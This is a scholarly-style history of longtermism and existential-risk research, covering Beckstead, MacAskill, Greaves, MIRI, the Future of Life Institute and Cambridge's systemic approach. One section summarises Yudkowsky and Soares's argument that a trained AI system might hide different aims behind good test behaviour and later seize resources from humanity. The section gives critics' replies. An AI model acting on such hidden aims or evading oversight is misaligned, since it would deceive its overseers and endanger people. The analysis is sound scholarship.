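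Beckstead used "trajectory change" more broadly than the definition given earlier, counting existential catastrophes as extreme cases. He was more interested in showing that small changes can matter too. If survival is otherwise likely, a lasting improvement in values that makes the whole future 0.1% better is worth about as much as reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, and it might be easier to achieve. It is hard to know which changes will last. Beckstead accepted that nobody could have predicted the effects of the life of Jesus, and he thought guessing at specific small changes would be less useful than ranking specific existential risks.

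He therefore distinguished between targeted and broad efforts. Targeted efforts, such as deflecting an asteroid, aim at a particular effect on the far future. Broad efforts, such as improving education for talented young people, rely on benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. Beckstead does not say in the dissertation which kind is better. The answer matters a great deal in practice because, if broad efforts are best, people who have never thought about the far future may already be doing much of what he recommends.

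The effects of broad efforts, such as speeding up progress, are very uncertain. Faster progress by itself could bring benefits forward by decades at most, which is little compared with 10,000 years. But it might also shorten a dangerous period. Beckstead supposed that the next century carries a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war ends humanity. If getting through the century a year faster reduces the chance of war between these powers by a hundredth, it reduces extinction risk by one in 100 million and adds 100 expected years. He admitted that another calculation might just as well show a loss of 100 years, for example because dangerous technologies also arrive sooner, but he doubted that the effects would cancel out.

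The distinction also led Beckstead to conclusions that conflicted with the movement's early priorities. He came to think reducing suffering on factory farms was much less important relative to other causes than he had believed, because it has few lasting effects. He also wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Critics later quoted this passage often. Its argument depends on an empirical claim about lasting effects that Beckstead did not test, and elsewhere in the dissertation he says nobody knows how far ordinary good deeds affect the distant future. Even if he was right about the effects, the passage does not show that donors should give to rich countries, because saving a life usually costs much less in poor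 ones.

### His case against person-affecting views

People who hold a person-affecting view reject Additionality. They argue that a happy child is not better off for having been born, because if the child had not been born, no one would have existed to be worse off. Beckstead replied that the same reasoning applies to a child who will live for a few years in pain that doctors cannot fully relieve. Having this child would then be no worse than having none, which almost nobody accepts.

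Defenders of the view can respond, as Narveson did, by counting bad lives but not good ones. Beckstead saw no theoretical reason to care about a child who would be harmed by being born but ignore one who would benefit. The response also has strange results. In one of his cases, nearly everyone in the future has an excellent life, but a very small percentage have a disease that makes life not worth living. If only the bad lives count, it would be better for humanity to die out. In another, everyone agrees to have no children and is slightly happier as a result. The response implies that nothing has gone wrong, even though humanity disappears.

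A moderate version gives some weight to people who might never exist, but less than to everyone else. This does little to weaken Beckstead's conclusion, because counting future people at half weight only reduces his hundredfold advantage to fiftyfold. It also implies an odd ranking of two medical programmes that Parfit described. One treats women who are already pregnant, and the other warns women to delay conception for two months. Each results in 1,000 fewer children with a disability, but the second also changes which children are born. The programmes seem equally good, yet at half weight the first is twice as good as the second.

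Beckstead admitted that his own position also has an implausible result. A philanthropist might have to choose between restoring the sight of ten blind people and paying couples to have ten extra children, who would all have good lives. If new lives count in full, paying the couples looks better, because the children will have sight and everything else that a good life contains. Beckstead still judged that person-affecting views have worse problems overall.

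That judgement is in tension with another part of the dissertation, where he argues that moral intuitions are unreliable, especially about vast and unfamiliar subjects such as the far future. Human extinction is one of those subjects, and his strongest cases against person-affecting views rely on readers' intuitions about it. In his defence, he argues that we should judge a theory by how it handles whole classes of cases, not by a few counterexamples.

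In a simpler version of the argument, Beckstead avoided much of this dispute by starting with the conservation of natural resources. It is clearly important that future generations live well, he argued, and it seems natural that conservation matters in proportion to the number of people it will affect. By analogy, if humanity survives into the distant future, it is very important that its future goes well. This should persuade many people who are indifferent to whether future people exist, but it supports only improving the future and gives no reason to prevent extinction.

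### The problem of fanaticism

The objection that troubled Beckstead most concerns Risk Neutrality. If each good century adds the same value however many came before it, there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Anyone who also maximises expected value and thinks infinitely good outcomes are possible must prefer even a tiny chance of one to the certainty of an ordinary good. Beckstead called this view fanaticism. A government that accepted it would have to judge a low-income housing programme mainly by the probability that it leads to infinite happiness.

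If the value of an outcome has an upper limit, further gains count for less and less as the total approaches it. People with very good prospects should then refuse even a minute risk for the sake of an enormous improvement. The value of what we do would also depend on how much good already exists in distant parts of the universe, as in the asteroid story. Beckstead argued that the only other solution is to rank options in a circle, so that A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, which is better than A.

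Beckstead had no solution. He recommended that people go on using his main argument and generally ignore far-fetched chances of infinite or enormous value until someone finds a consistent set of principles that does better. This gives no rule for deciding which chances are far-fetched. On his figures, there is a one in ten billion chance that a one-in-a-million reduction in risk prevents a catastrophe and that humanity then lasts 100 trillion years. Some people would ignore that chance, even though it is a million times larger than the one Pascal gave the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue, and they would then have to give up most of the case for the overwhelming importance of the far future. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the dissertation, Beckstead accepted that if his ethical assumptions were significantly weaker, other priorities such as health in developing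 countries would become more pressing.

### Who coined "longtermism"

MacAskill (2019), in *Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that the view had no name until recently, and that people usually spoke of those interested in reducing existential risk. Ord was writing a book on the subject, and he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began discussing a better term. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017. Beard and Torres write that the name came from Beckstead's dissertation, but its title and abstract refer to "shaping the far future", and Beckstead calls his case "the rough future-shaping argument".

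MacAskill's account is more convincing. He is relying on his own memory, but he had read every chapter of the dissertation and cites it in his post for a claim similar to strong longtermism, so he is unlikely to have missed the word there. Business writers had long used "long-termism", usually with a hyphen, to mean investing and managing with distant returns in mind. MacAskill was the first to propose the word as the name of this ethical view. Ord and Carlsmith had prompted the search for a name, and Beckstead had already made the fullest argument for the view.

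In 2017 MacAskill used "longtermism" to mean what he later called strong longtermism. By July 2019 he preferred to use "longtermism" alone for a weaker claim, which he expected to appeal to much of the public. He expected the stronger claim to meet a lot of resistance. He pointed out that environmentalists say protecting the environment is important, not that it is always the most important thing.

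MacAskill tentatively defined longtermism as the view that people who live in the future matter just as much as people alive now, that society currently favours the present, and that we should act to correct this. Under this definition, longtermism would become false if society came to care enough about the future. MacAskill accepted that result because nobody would then need the idea. Hilary Greaves suggested defining longtermism as the view that an outcome has the same value whenever it occurs. MacAskill thought this too broad, since it would include people who believe that nobody can usefully influence the distant future.

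The weaker definition made longtermism easier to accept and let longtermists still give most of their money to fight malaria. Such giving is much harder to justify under Beckstead's thesis. Greaves and MacAskill argued for the stronger claim in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They named Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents and tried to show that the conclusion follows from a much wider range of moral views.

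## Research centres and campaign groups beyond Oxford, 2000 to 2026

Oxford philosophers supplied most of the arguments for longtermism, but several organisations elsewhere set out to reduce existential risk for their own reasons. Many of their staff worry mainly about people alive today. The founder of the oldest of these organisations soon came to see its original aim as dangerous.

### Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

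Eliezer Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Beard and Torres give 2005 as the founding year, but MIRI's own history gives 2000, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July 2000.

The "singularity" was a predicted period in which machine intelligence would advance so fast that it changed human life irreversibly. Yudkowsky belonged to a group of transhumanists who thought this would be good and wanted to help it along, so the institute first aimed to speed up the development of machines more intelligent than people. By 2003 he had realised that such machines would not automatically share human values. The institute moved most of its research to the problem of making them do so, which researchers now call alignment.

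Between 2006 and 2012 Yudkowsky wrote the blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI that led to the forum LessWrong. From 2013 the institute concentrated on mathematics, studying, for example, how a machine that rewrites its own program could reliably keep its goals. It also ran workshops to recruit people from other fields.

MIRI says its research did not succeed in time, and concedes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". In 2017 its leaders grew more worried that powerful AI might come soon, and by 2020 they doubted that their research or anyone else's would be ready. After the success of ChatGPT they turned to the public, and in 2024 they expanded the communications team and started a technical AI governance programme. MIRI now calls for a complete halt to AI development until someone solves alignment.

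### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in their book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every human will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet reliably read a system's aims from those numbers. Training rewards a system's behaviour, whatever aim produced it. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. A system that had learned to be helpful in training might likewise pursue something different once it had more options.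 If it were also far more capable than people, it would have uses for the energy and materials they live on, and they could not stop it from taking them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers would get only one attempt, because a method that works on a weak system must eventually be tested on one powerful enough to resist correction, and failure then would be final. They therefore propose an international ban, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Governments would have to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force. Bostrom had recommended much the same in 2002 for other technologies that could destroy the world.

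The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. The physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, but other reviewers found it alarmist or unconvincing. MacAskill, who shares many of the worries behind it, was disappointed. In a short online review, he objected that the comparison with evolution is weak, that the argument assumes a sudden jump in ability, and that an AI system can have slightly wrong aims without wanting to kill everyone.

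MacAskill's first two objections are strong. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan ahead, test a system and retrain it. If abilities grow gradually, engineers may also learn how to handle stronger systems from their mistakes with weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer with Bostrom's point that good behaviour in tests does not prove a system safe, but this does not show that disaster is nearly certain.

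Someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 10% should still be alarmed, even without counting future generations. But the lower figure weakens the case for the worldwide ban the book proposes, because a ban backed by military force would also be dangerous.

### The Future of Life Institute and its open letters

Tegmark and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It campaigns, makes grants and advises governments, aiming to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. The public knows it best for its open letters, whose demands have grown as AI has advanced.

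The January 2015 letter called for research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind signed it. Companies could easily support it because it did not require them to give anything up. A second letter that July called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

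In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter that called for all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory paused. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, and explained in *Time* magazine that it asked for too little.

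The statement of October 2025 came closer to his position. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The mix of signatories is evidence that the worry had spread well beyond effective altruism, though they probably agreed on little else. The statement did not specify who would judge whether its two conditions had been met.

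The institute has also worked on dangers other than AI. In 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, in a letter calling for "long-view leadership" on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Nearly 4,000 people signed the letter, which is closer to longtermism than the letters about AI.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024*, Tegmark and Aguirre say that years of its policy work helped shape the European Union's AI Act. They also report that California's governor vetoed a safety bill the institute had supported. That year the institute asked independent experts to assess the safety practices of six AI companies for a new AI Safety Index. The experts concluded that the companies trying to build human-level AI had no adequate plan for keeping it under control. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall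 grade, a C+.

The Future of Life Institute and MIRI now treat advanced AI as the most urgent danger and try to stop its development. Researchers at two other organisations came to doubt that anyone should study dangers one at a time.

### Baum, Cambridge and the systemic approach

Most early researchers sorted catastrophes by their main cause. They traced the steps from an asteroid or a virus to mass death and looked for a step they could block. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", after the medical term for the study of causes. The approach gives each specialist a clear task and suits asteroids well, because astronomers can find them and calculate their paths. Beard and Torres object that it works only when a few causal routes lead to disaster and each is simple enough to model.

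Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) combined two kinds of research that had developed separately. Earth scientists had proposed "planetary boundaries", which are limits on how far people can safely alter natural systems such as the climate, while researchers on global catastrophic risk had concentrated on threats to civilisation. Baum described the two as different but complementary in an account published by the institute (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2014).

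Baum and Handoh's combined framework includes a boundary for humanity as well as one for nature. Beyond the human boundary, people can no longer adapt to a change, and society shifts abruptly or irreversibly into a much worse state, possibly extinction. Nobody knows exactly where this boundary lies, so they treat it as a range over which the probability of such a shift rises from almost zero to almost one.

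Baum and Handoh illustrate this with phosphorus, which farmers need as fertiliser. Phosphorus that washes off fields feeds algae, and the decaying algae use up the oxygen in lakes and seas. They think the important question is whether crossing nature's boundary would also push humanity over its own. If people could replace the lost fish and recycle the fertiliser, a catastrophe for nature might not become one for civilisation. Beard and Torres consider the framework important but underdeveloped, and say researchers have applied it only informally.

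Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Price is a philosopher, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became a major donor to the field. The centre's staff came from many subjects, including ecology, genetics and disaster law. In 2016 it held its first conference on catastrophic risk. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* introduced a special journal issue that included many of the conference papers.

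Three legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen presented one of the most influential papers there. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrowed an equation from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is the external danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the point of contact between the two, such as the buildings' location in an earthquake zone. Taken literally, the equation implies that halving any of the three halves the risk. But nobody has measured all three on a common scale, so the equation is more useful as a checklist than for calculating a probability.

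Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food. Others result from omission, such as the lack of a plan to feed people without sunlight, or from negligence, such as the world's reliance on a few staple crops. Governments keep some on purpose. For example, a nuclear power may keep its missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, although its radar can give false alarms, because it believes this deters enemies.

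Liu and colleagues argue that a very large hazard can be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but that a minor shock could also cause one if it struck a fragile and closely connected world. They call such slow, complex collapses "boring apocalypses". They worry that governments might defeat a pandemic or prevent a nuclear war, feel safe, and then lose civilisation to social strife or the collapse of ecosystems a few decades later.

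Avin, Wintle and colleagues at Cambridge developed a similar scheme in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018). It classifies dangers by which critical system they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. These failures can be individual, such as thinking only about the short term, or institutional. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, for instance, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

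### One eruption, two methods

A volcanic super-eruption shows the difference between the methods. Someone who studies hazards one by one first estimates how often such eruptions occur, then traces the effects. Particles thrown into the upper atmosphere block sunlight, harvests fail and people starve. Nobody can break this chain at its start by preventing the eruption, so the researcher can recommend better monitoring of volcanoes and may then move on to a danger that people can stop.

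A researcher taking the systemic approach starts with the food supply. The eruption is the hazard, the worldwide loss of sunlight is the exposure, and the vulnerability is that nearly all farming depends on sunlight. The damage may also cascade if governments ban food exports, causing hunger in countries that import grain. Riots could then disrupt power and water supplies, and Avin and colleagues warn that such shocks may do more harm than the original failure.

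A large asteroid or a nuclear war would also block sunlight, so Avin and colleagues suggest looking at all three dangers together and considering ways to produce food without sunlight, which would help in each case.

As an invented example of how much difference this could make, suppose the chance of a global famine this century is 1% from nuclear war, 0.01% from a super-eruption and 0.0001% from an asteroid, and that emergency food production would prevent half of these famines.

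| Measure | Reduction in the chance of famine |
|---|---|
| Asteroid defence that halves the risk of an impact | 0.00005 percentage points |
| Emergency food, for eruptions alone | 0.005 percentage points |
| Emergency food, for all three dangers | about 0.505 percentage points |
| Diplomacy that halves the risk of nuclear war | 0.5 percentage points |

On these figures, emergency food is about 10,000 times as valuable as asteroid defence. A researcher who studied only asteroids would probably never have considered it. But almost all of its benefit comes from feeding people after a nuclear war, and diplomacy that halved the chance of such a war would prevent nearly as much famine and also save people the bombs would have killed. The systemic method led to a good option, but choosing between options still requires a probability for each hazard. Avin and colleagues accept this, and write that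 a policy that helps against several dangers does not automatically deserve priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

### How far the systemic approach goes

The approach attracts people who reject longtermism. The philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, whose work Beard and Torres summarise, complains that the field prefers "sexy" risks, which are sudden, involve impressive technology and fall within one academic discipline. She wants more work on gradual problems such as soil erosion, water shortages and population growth. She judges human extinction by the harm to the people alive at the time, so she has less reason to focus on the few dangers that could kill everyone.

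The claim that ordinary shocks could end civilisation permanently is harder to support. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island, where they say people felled too many palms and the food system failed. In 2024, however, geneticists who studied the DNA of past islanders reported no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived. Even where a society did collapse, people elsewhere survived. Liu and colleagues reply that the world's societies have now merged into one, so a failure could spread everywhere. That is a good reason to expect larger disasters, but it does not show that the survivors could never recover.

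Resilience also does little against the most extreme hazards. Liu and colleagues mention a physics experiment that would make the whole region around the Earth uninhabitable, however strong its institutions. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would be similar, because it could work around any defence. This may be the main reason MIRI wants a ban while Cambridge researchers study food supplies and government. The systemic approach suits weaker AI systems better. A surveillance system that finds a terrorist making a virus could also help a dictator find dissidents, or reveal the hidden missiles on which nuclear deterrence relies.

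The contrast with Oxford is smaller than it can seem. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues at Bostrom's institute recommended preventing disasters, responding before they spread, and ensuring that some people survive. The last two measures do not depend on stopping the original hazard. Some critics, including Cremer and Kemp in *Democratising Risk* (2021), thought the field had not changed enough. Cremer and Kemp also wanted democratic deliberation about which futures to aim for.

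Systemic research has continued at Cambridge and reached the United Nations. In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021) applied it to climate change, which Bostrom had ranked near the bottom of his list of dangers. According to the reprint of Avin and colleagues in a 2024 anthology, their scheme guided much of the Cambridge centre's research. *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, a paper for the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), compares four possible worlds, in which catastrophic risk is either high or low and the planetary boundaries are either crossed or intact. The world's development goals suffer in all of them except the one with low risk and intact boundaries.

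### Groups that put the prevention of suffering first

A few longtermist organisations think that the worst possible future is one in which humanity or its successors survive. They try to prevent s-risks, which are risks of far more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history. For example, a civilisation might settle the galaxy and create vast numbers of digital minds in misery. The Foundational Research Institute did much of the early work. It became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, when it was concentrating on preventing destructive conflicts between advanced AI systems. The Center for Reducing Suffering began the same year and has a broader focus that includes animals. Beard and Torres describe the focus on s-risks as a minority position within effective altruism, but they see an important insight in it, since people who cannot agree on a utopia would probably agree that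 pervasive pain and oppression are terrible. People who agree on that can still disagree about how much happiness would outweigh a given amount of suffering, so supporters of these groups can disagree about whether human extinction would be bad.

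## The Global Priorities Institute and the academic debate, 2018 to 2025

Nick Beckstead argued for the importance of shaping the far future in his doctoral dissertation, and effective altruists discussed his argument mostly among themselves. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who began in the philosophy of physics, wanted academic philosophers and economists to work on these questions. She and her colleagues founded the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Its researchers wrote the best-known defence of strong longtermism and several of the most careful objections to it.

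### An institute for neglected questions

The Global Priorities Institute gives 2018 as its founding year, although a note from The Portobello Bookshop describes Greaves as its founding director from 2017 to 2022. The institute's staff studied unresolved questions that matter to anyone who wants to do the most good, counting everyone's good impartially. Universities neglected many of these questions at the time, so the staff also tried to interest other academics in them. The institute favoured projects that normal academic research was unlikely to produce.

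The institute's philosophers published in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, although neglected subjects can be hard to publish on. Economists linked to the institute published in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, often on broader subjects such as discounting and population growth. Vivalt noted in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that the economic research had been largely theoretical, and said she wanted more empirical work. She had once compared studies of bed nets, deworming and cash transfers, hoping to identify the best programmes, and found that the results varied a great deal. She reasoned that if effects are so hard to predict in a well-studied field, it must be even harder to know what to do where there is less evidence.

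Over seven years the institute held 20 academic workshops and set up annual lectures in memory of Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. It also trained young economists, who went on to universities such as MIT and Stanford. Later it added psychologists and did more work on AI, including on whether AI systems could be conscious. Open Philanthropy supported it repeatedly, including with two grants totalling £2.4 million for running costs. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, and its published history gives no reason.

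### The claim about value

Greaves and MacAskill circulated *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a working paper in September 2019. They rewrote it in June 2021 and published it in a peer-reviewed collection in 2025. Their main thesis concerns which options are best, and it leaves open what anyone must do. Philosophers call such a claim "axiological", meaning that it is about value. In the 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, it has two parts. In the most important decisions that people face today,

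1. every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future, and
2. every option that is near-best overall brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill consider how a society or a philanthropist should spend money on doing good, and which career a person should choose. They judge each option by what people know when they choose, rather than by how things turn out, and measure its benefits against wasting the money. They take the far future to start about 100 years from now.

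To establish the thesis, they need only one option whose expected far-future benefits greatly exceed the best anyone could achieve in the near future. Suppose the best near-term project is worth 1 unit and some far-future project is worth 1,000. Any option better than the far-future project can get at most 1 unit from its near-term effects, so nearly all its value must also lie in the far future. Greaves and Tarsney set out the same reasoning.

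Greaves and MacAskill use bed nets as their near-term project. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that a more speculative near-term project might do better, and they leave out any long-run effects of the nets.

### How many people the future might hold

Greaves and MacAskill started with how long humanity might last. One estimate, based on how long Homo sapiens has already survived natural hazards, is at least 87,000 years, while comparison with other mammals suggests about a million. Humanity might last far longer if it settles space, and there could be many more people if computers can support conscious minds. Greaves and MacAskill took six scenarios from Newberry.

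| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future people depends mostly on the largest scenarios, and pessimism makes little difference to it. A 50% chance that nobody lives in the future only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people.

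Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future people, which they consider lower than any reasonable figure. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way is enough to reach it. Because readers might distrust a conclusion that depends on such remote possibilities, they added a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate excludes space settlement and digital minds, and is based on ten billion people living on Earth in each century for a million years.

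### What $100 would buy

The calculation that matters most in the paper concerns artificial superintelligence. Surveys of experts had put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at 1–10%. Greaves and MacAskill assumed only a 0.1% chance over the coming century. They also estimated that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen:

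0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or a reduction of 0.001 percentage points.

$1 billion is ten million times $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by 10⁻¹². Multiplying by the 10¹⁴ people of the restricted estimate gives 100 lives. They made similar calculations for detecting the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics.

| Expected future people | Asteroids | Pandemics | AI | Bed nets |
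|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.025 |

*Lives saved, in expectation, per $100.*

Without space settlement or digital minds, only the AI project is better than bed nets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard data exist on how much AI safety work achieves, and the 1% is their own guess. On the restricted estimate, that guess would have to be 4,000 times too high for bed nets to match the AI project. They say bed nets would be better if the risk were 0.001% and the spending removed only 0.001% of it, which would yield 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but grant that the issue is contentious.

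The AI example also matters to them because it does not depend on the total view. A dictator with a superintelligent system might rule a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. On most moral views, preventing that would be a benefit, even if the future is likely to be bad overall.

The argument fails under even a modest discount on future wellbeing. At 1% a year, with a constant population, everything after the next 100 years is worth a little under 60% as much as those 100 years. (The figure in the 2019 version is a third, which is close to the later period's share of the total value.) Greaves and MacAskill reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, though economists are more divided.

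They also replied to readers who doubt that any known project works, arguing that society could fund research to find a better one or save its money until one appears. In 1790, for example, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be paid out over 200 years. By 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Someone who rejects the argument as impractical must therefore think that no useful project exists now and that nobody is likely to find one later. The reply depends on future trustees and governments using the money as its donors intended.

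### From the best option to what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill's second argument for the claim about duty is that one ought to choose a near-best option when an enormous amount of value is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and the choice breaks no serious moral rule, such as the one against torture. They think today's most important decisions meet these conditions. They point to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and accept danger.

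Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to a great many people can add up to a duty. A donation to AI safety gives any particular future person only a minute chance of a better life, whereas a donation for bed nets gives children alive today a substantial one. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made little difference to any particular person, yet could have had a duty to fight. They concede that nobody in their examples has to pass up a chance to save many identified people. Donors who give up bed nets for the sake of the far future may have to, which weakens the comparison. Emma Curran develops the objection in "Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People".

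Another objection, based on the Non-Identity Problem, is that nobody in the far future could complain about our choices, because those choices affect who is born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also affects who is born, and that most of the damage from warming will fall on people not yet born. If the objection worked, governments would have little duty to prevent that damage.

They don't think their argument would justify atrocities, because rules against killing may be close to absolute and there is nearly always another way to get most of the same benefit. For example, they write that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

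### What changed between the versions

The 2019 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Greaves and MacAskill, applied strong longtermism to "a wide class of decision situations". Its central case was Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000. It assumed 10¹⁵ future people, based on a 1% chance that humanity lasts for the Earth's remaining billion years. The 2021 version limited the claim to the most important decisions and began with society's spending. Its main estimate was 10²⁴ future people, and its restricted estimate was 10¹⁴.

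The most controversial change in the 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* was the removal of a sentence from the main text. The 2019 version said that, in evaluating actions, we can at first "often simply ignore all the effects" of the next 100 or even 1,000 years. Short-run effects would be little more than tie-breakers. In *against longtermism*, Masrani took this to mean that one should simply ignore the consequences of one's actions over that period. He left out the qualifications "often" and "in the first instance", but the sentence was easy to read that way. In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill say that near-term benefits can be large in absolute terms. A weaker form of the idea remains in the first part of their definition, which implies that one can find the near-best options by looking at the far future first.

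The 2019 version also treated speeding up progress as a way to help the far future, which is not among the main examples in the 2021 version. The 2019 version presented the possibility that the effects of our actions might fade with time as the most serious objection. The 2021 version listed the argument's weakest points as the cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness and fanaticism, and its replies on the last two were much longer than those in 2019.

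### Tarsney on influence that fades

Christian Tarsney, who also worked at the institute, examined the worry that the effects of our actions fade over time in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", published in *Synthese* in 2023. He considered attempts to move the world into a better lasting state, such as one in which humanity survives. Later events can cancel the difference these attempts make. Humanity might survive this century because of our efforts and then die out in the next, or it might have survived without them.

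Suppose that the chance of such an event is *r* each year, and that our success is worth *b* in every year until it happens. The chance that our influence lasts for *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. Adding up the benefits over all years gives

*b* + *b*(1 − *r*) + *b*(1 − *r*)² + … = *b* ÷ *r*.

If *r* is one in 1,000, success is worth 1,000 years of benefit, however long the universe lasts. An estimate that assumed a billion years of benefit would be too high by a factor of a million.

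If civilisation keeps expanding through space at a steady speed, the volume it reaches grows with the cube of time, and the annual benefit may grow at the same rate. The total benefit is then proportional to 1 ÷ *r*⁴. Making *r* ten times smaller therefore multiplies the value of success by ten thousand, compared with ten for a civilisation of constant size.

Nobody knows *r*, and averaging over the possibilities favours the far future. Suppose there is a 99% chance that *r* is one in 100 and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. Even without expansion, the expected total is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,100 years of benefit, 99% of which comes from the less likely value of *r*.

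Tarsney concluded that longtermism does well if we maximise expected value and are willing to act on minuscule chances of astronomical rewards. But he also concluded that, on some widely held views about how the world works, it does well only because of those chances.

### Thorstad and the time of perils

David Thorstad, another philosopher at the institute, was one of its most persistent critics of longtermism. His paper "The scope of longtermism" (2021) suggested that longtermism may hold in fewer decisions than many of its supporters suppose. "High Risk, Low Reward" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023) challenged the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

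Many advocates believe that existential risk is high, and they take this to make reducing it more valuable. Suppose that the risk is *r* in every century, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. Let *V* be the expected value of this century and all later ones. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and faces the same prospects again:

*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*).

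Solving this gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. Surviving this century is therefore worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v* ÷ *r*. Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth removes two percentage points and is worth a tenth of a century. If it is 1%, the same proportional cut removes a tenth of a percentage point but is worth exactly as much, because a lower risk leaves a longer future to save. Even abolishing this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. If we compare equal cuts in percentage points, pessimism makes each cut less valuable, since a one-point cut is worth 0.01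 × *v* ÷ *r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century.

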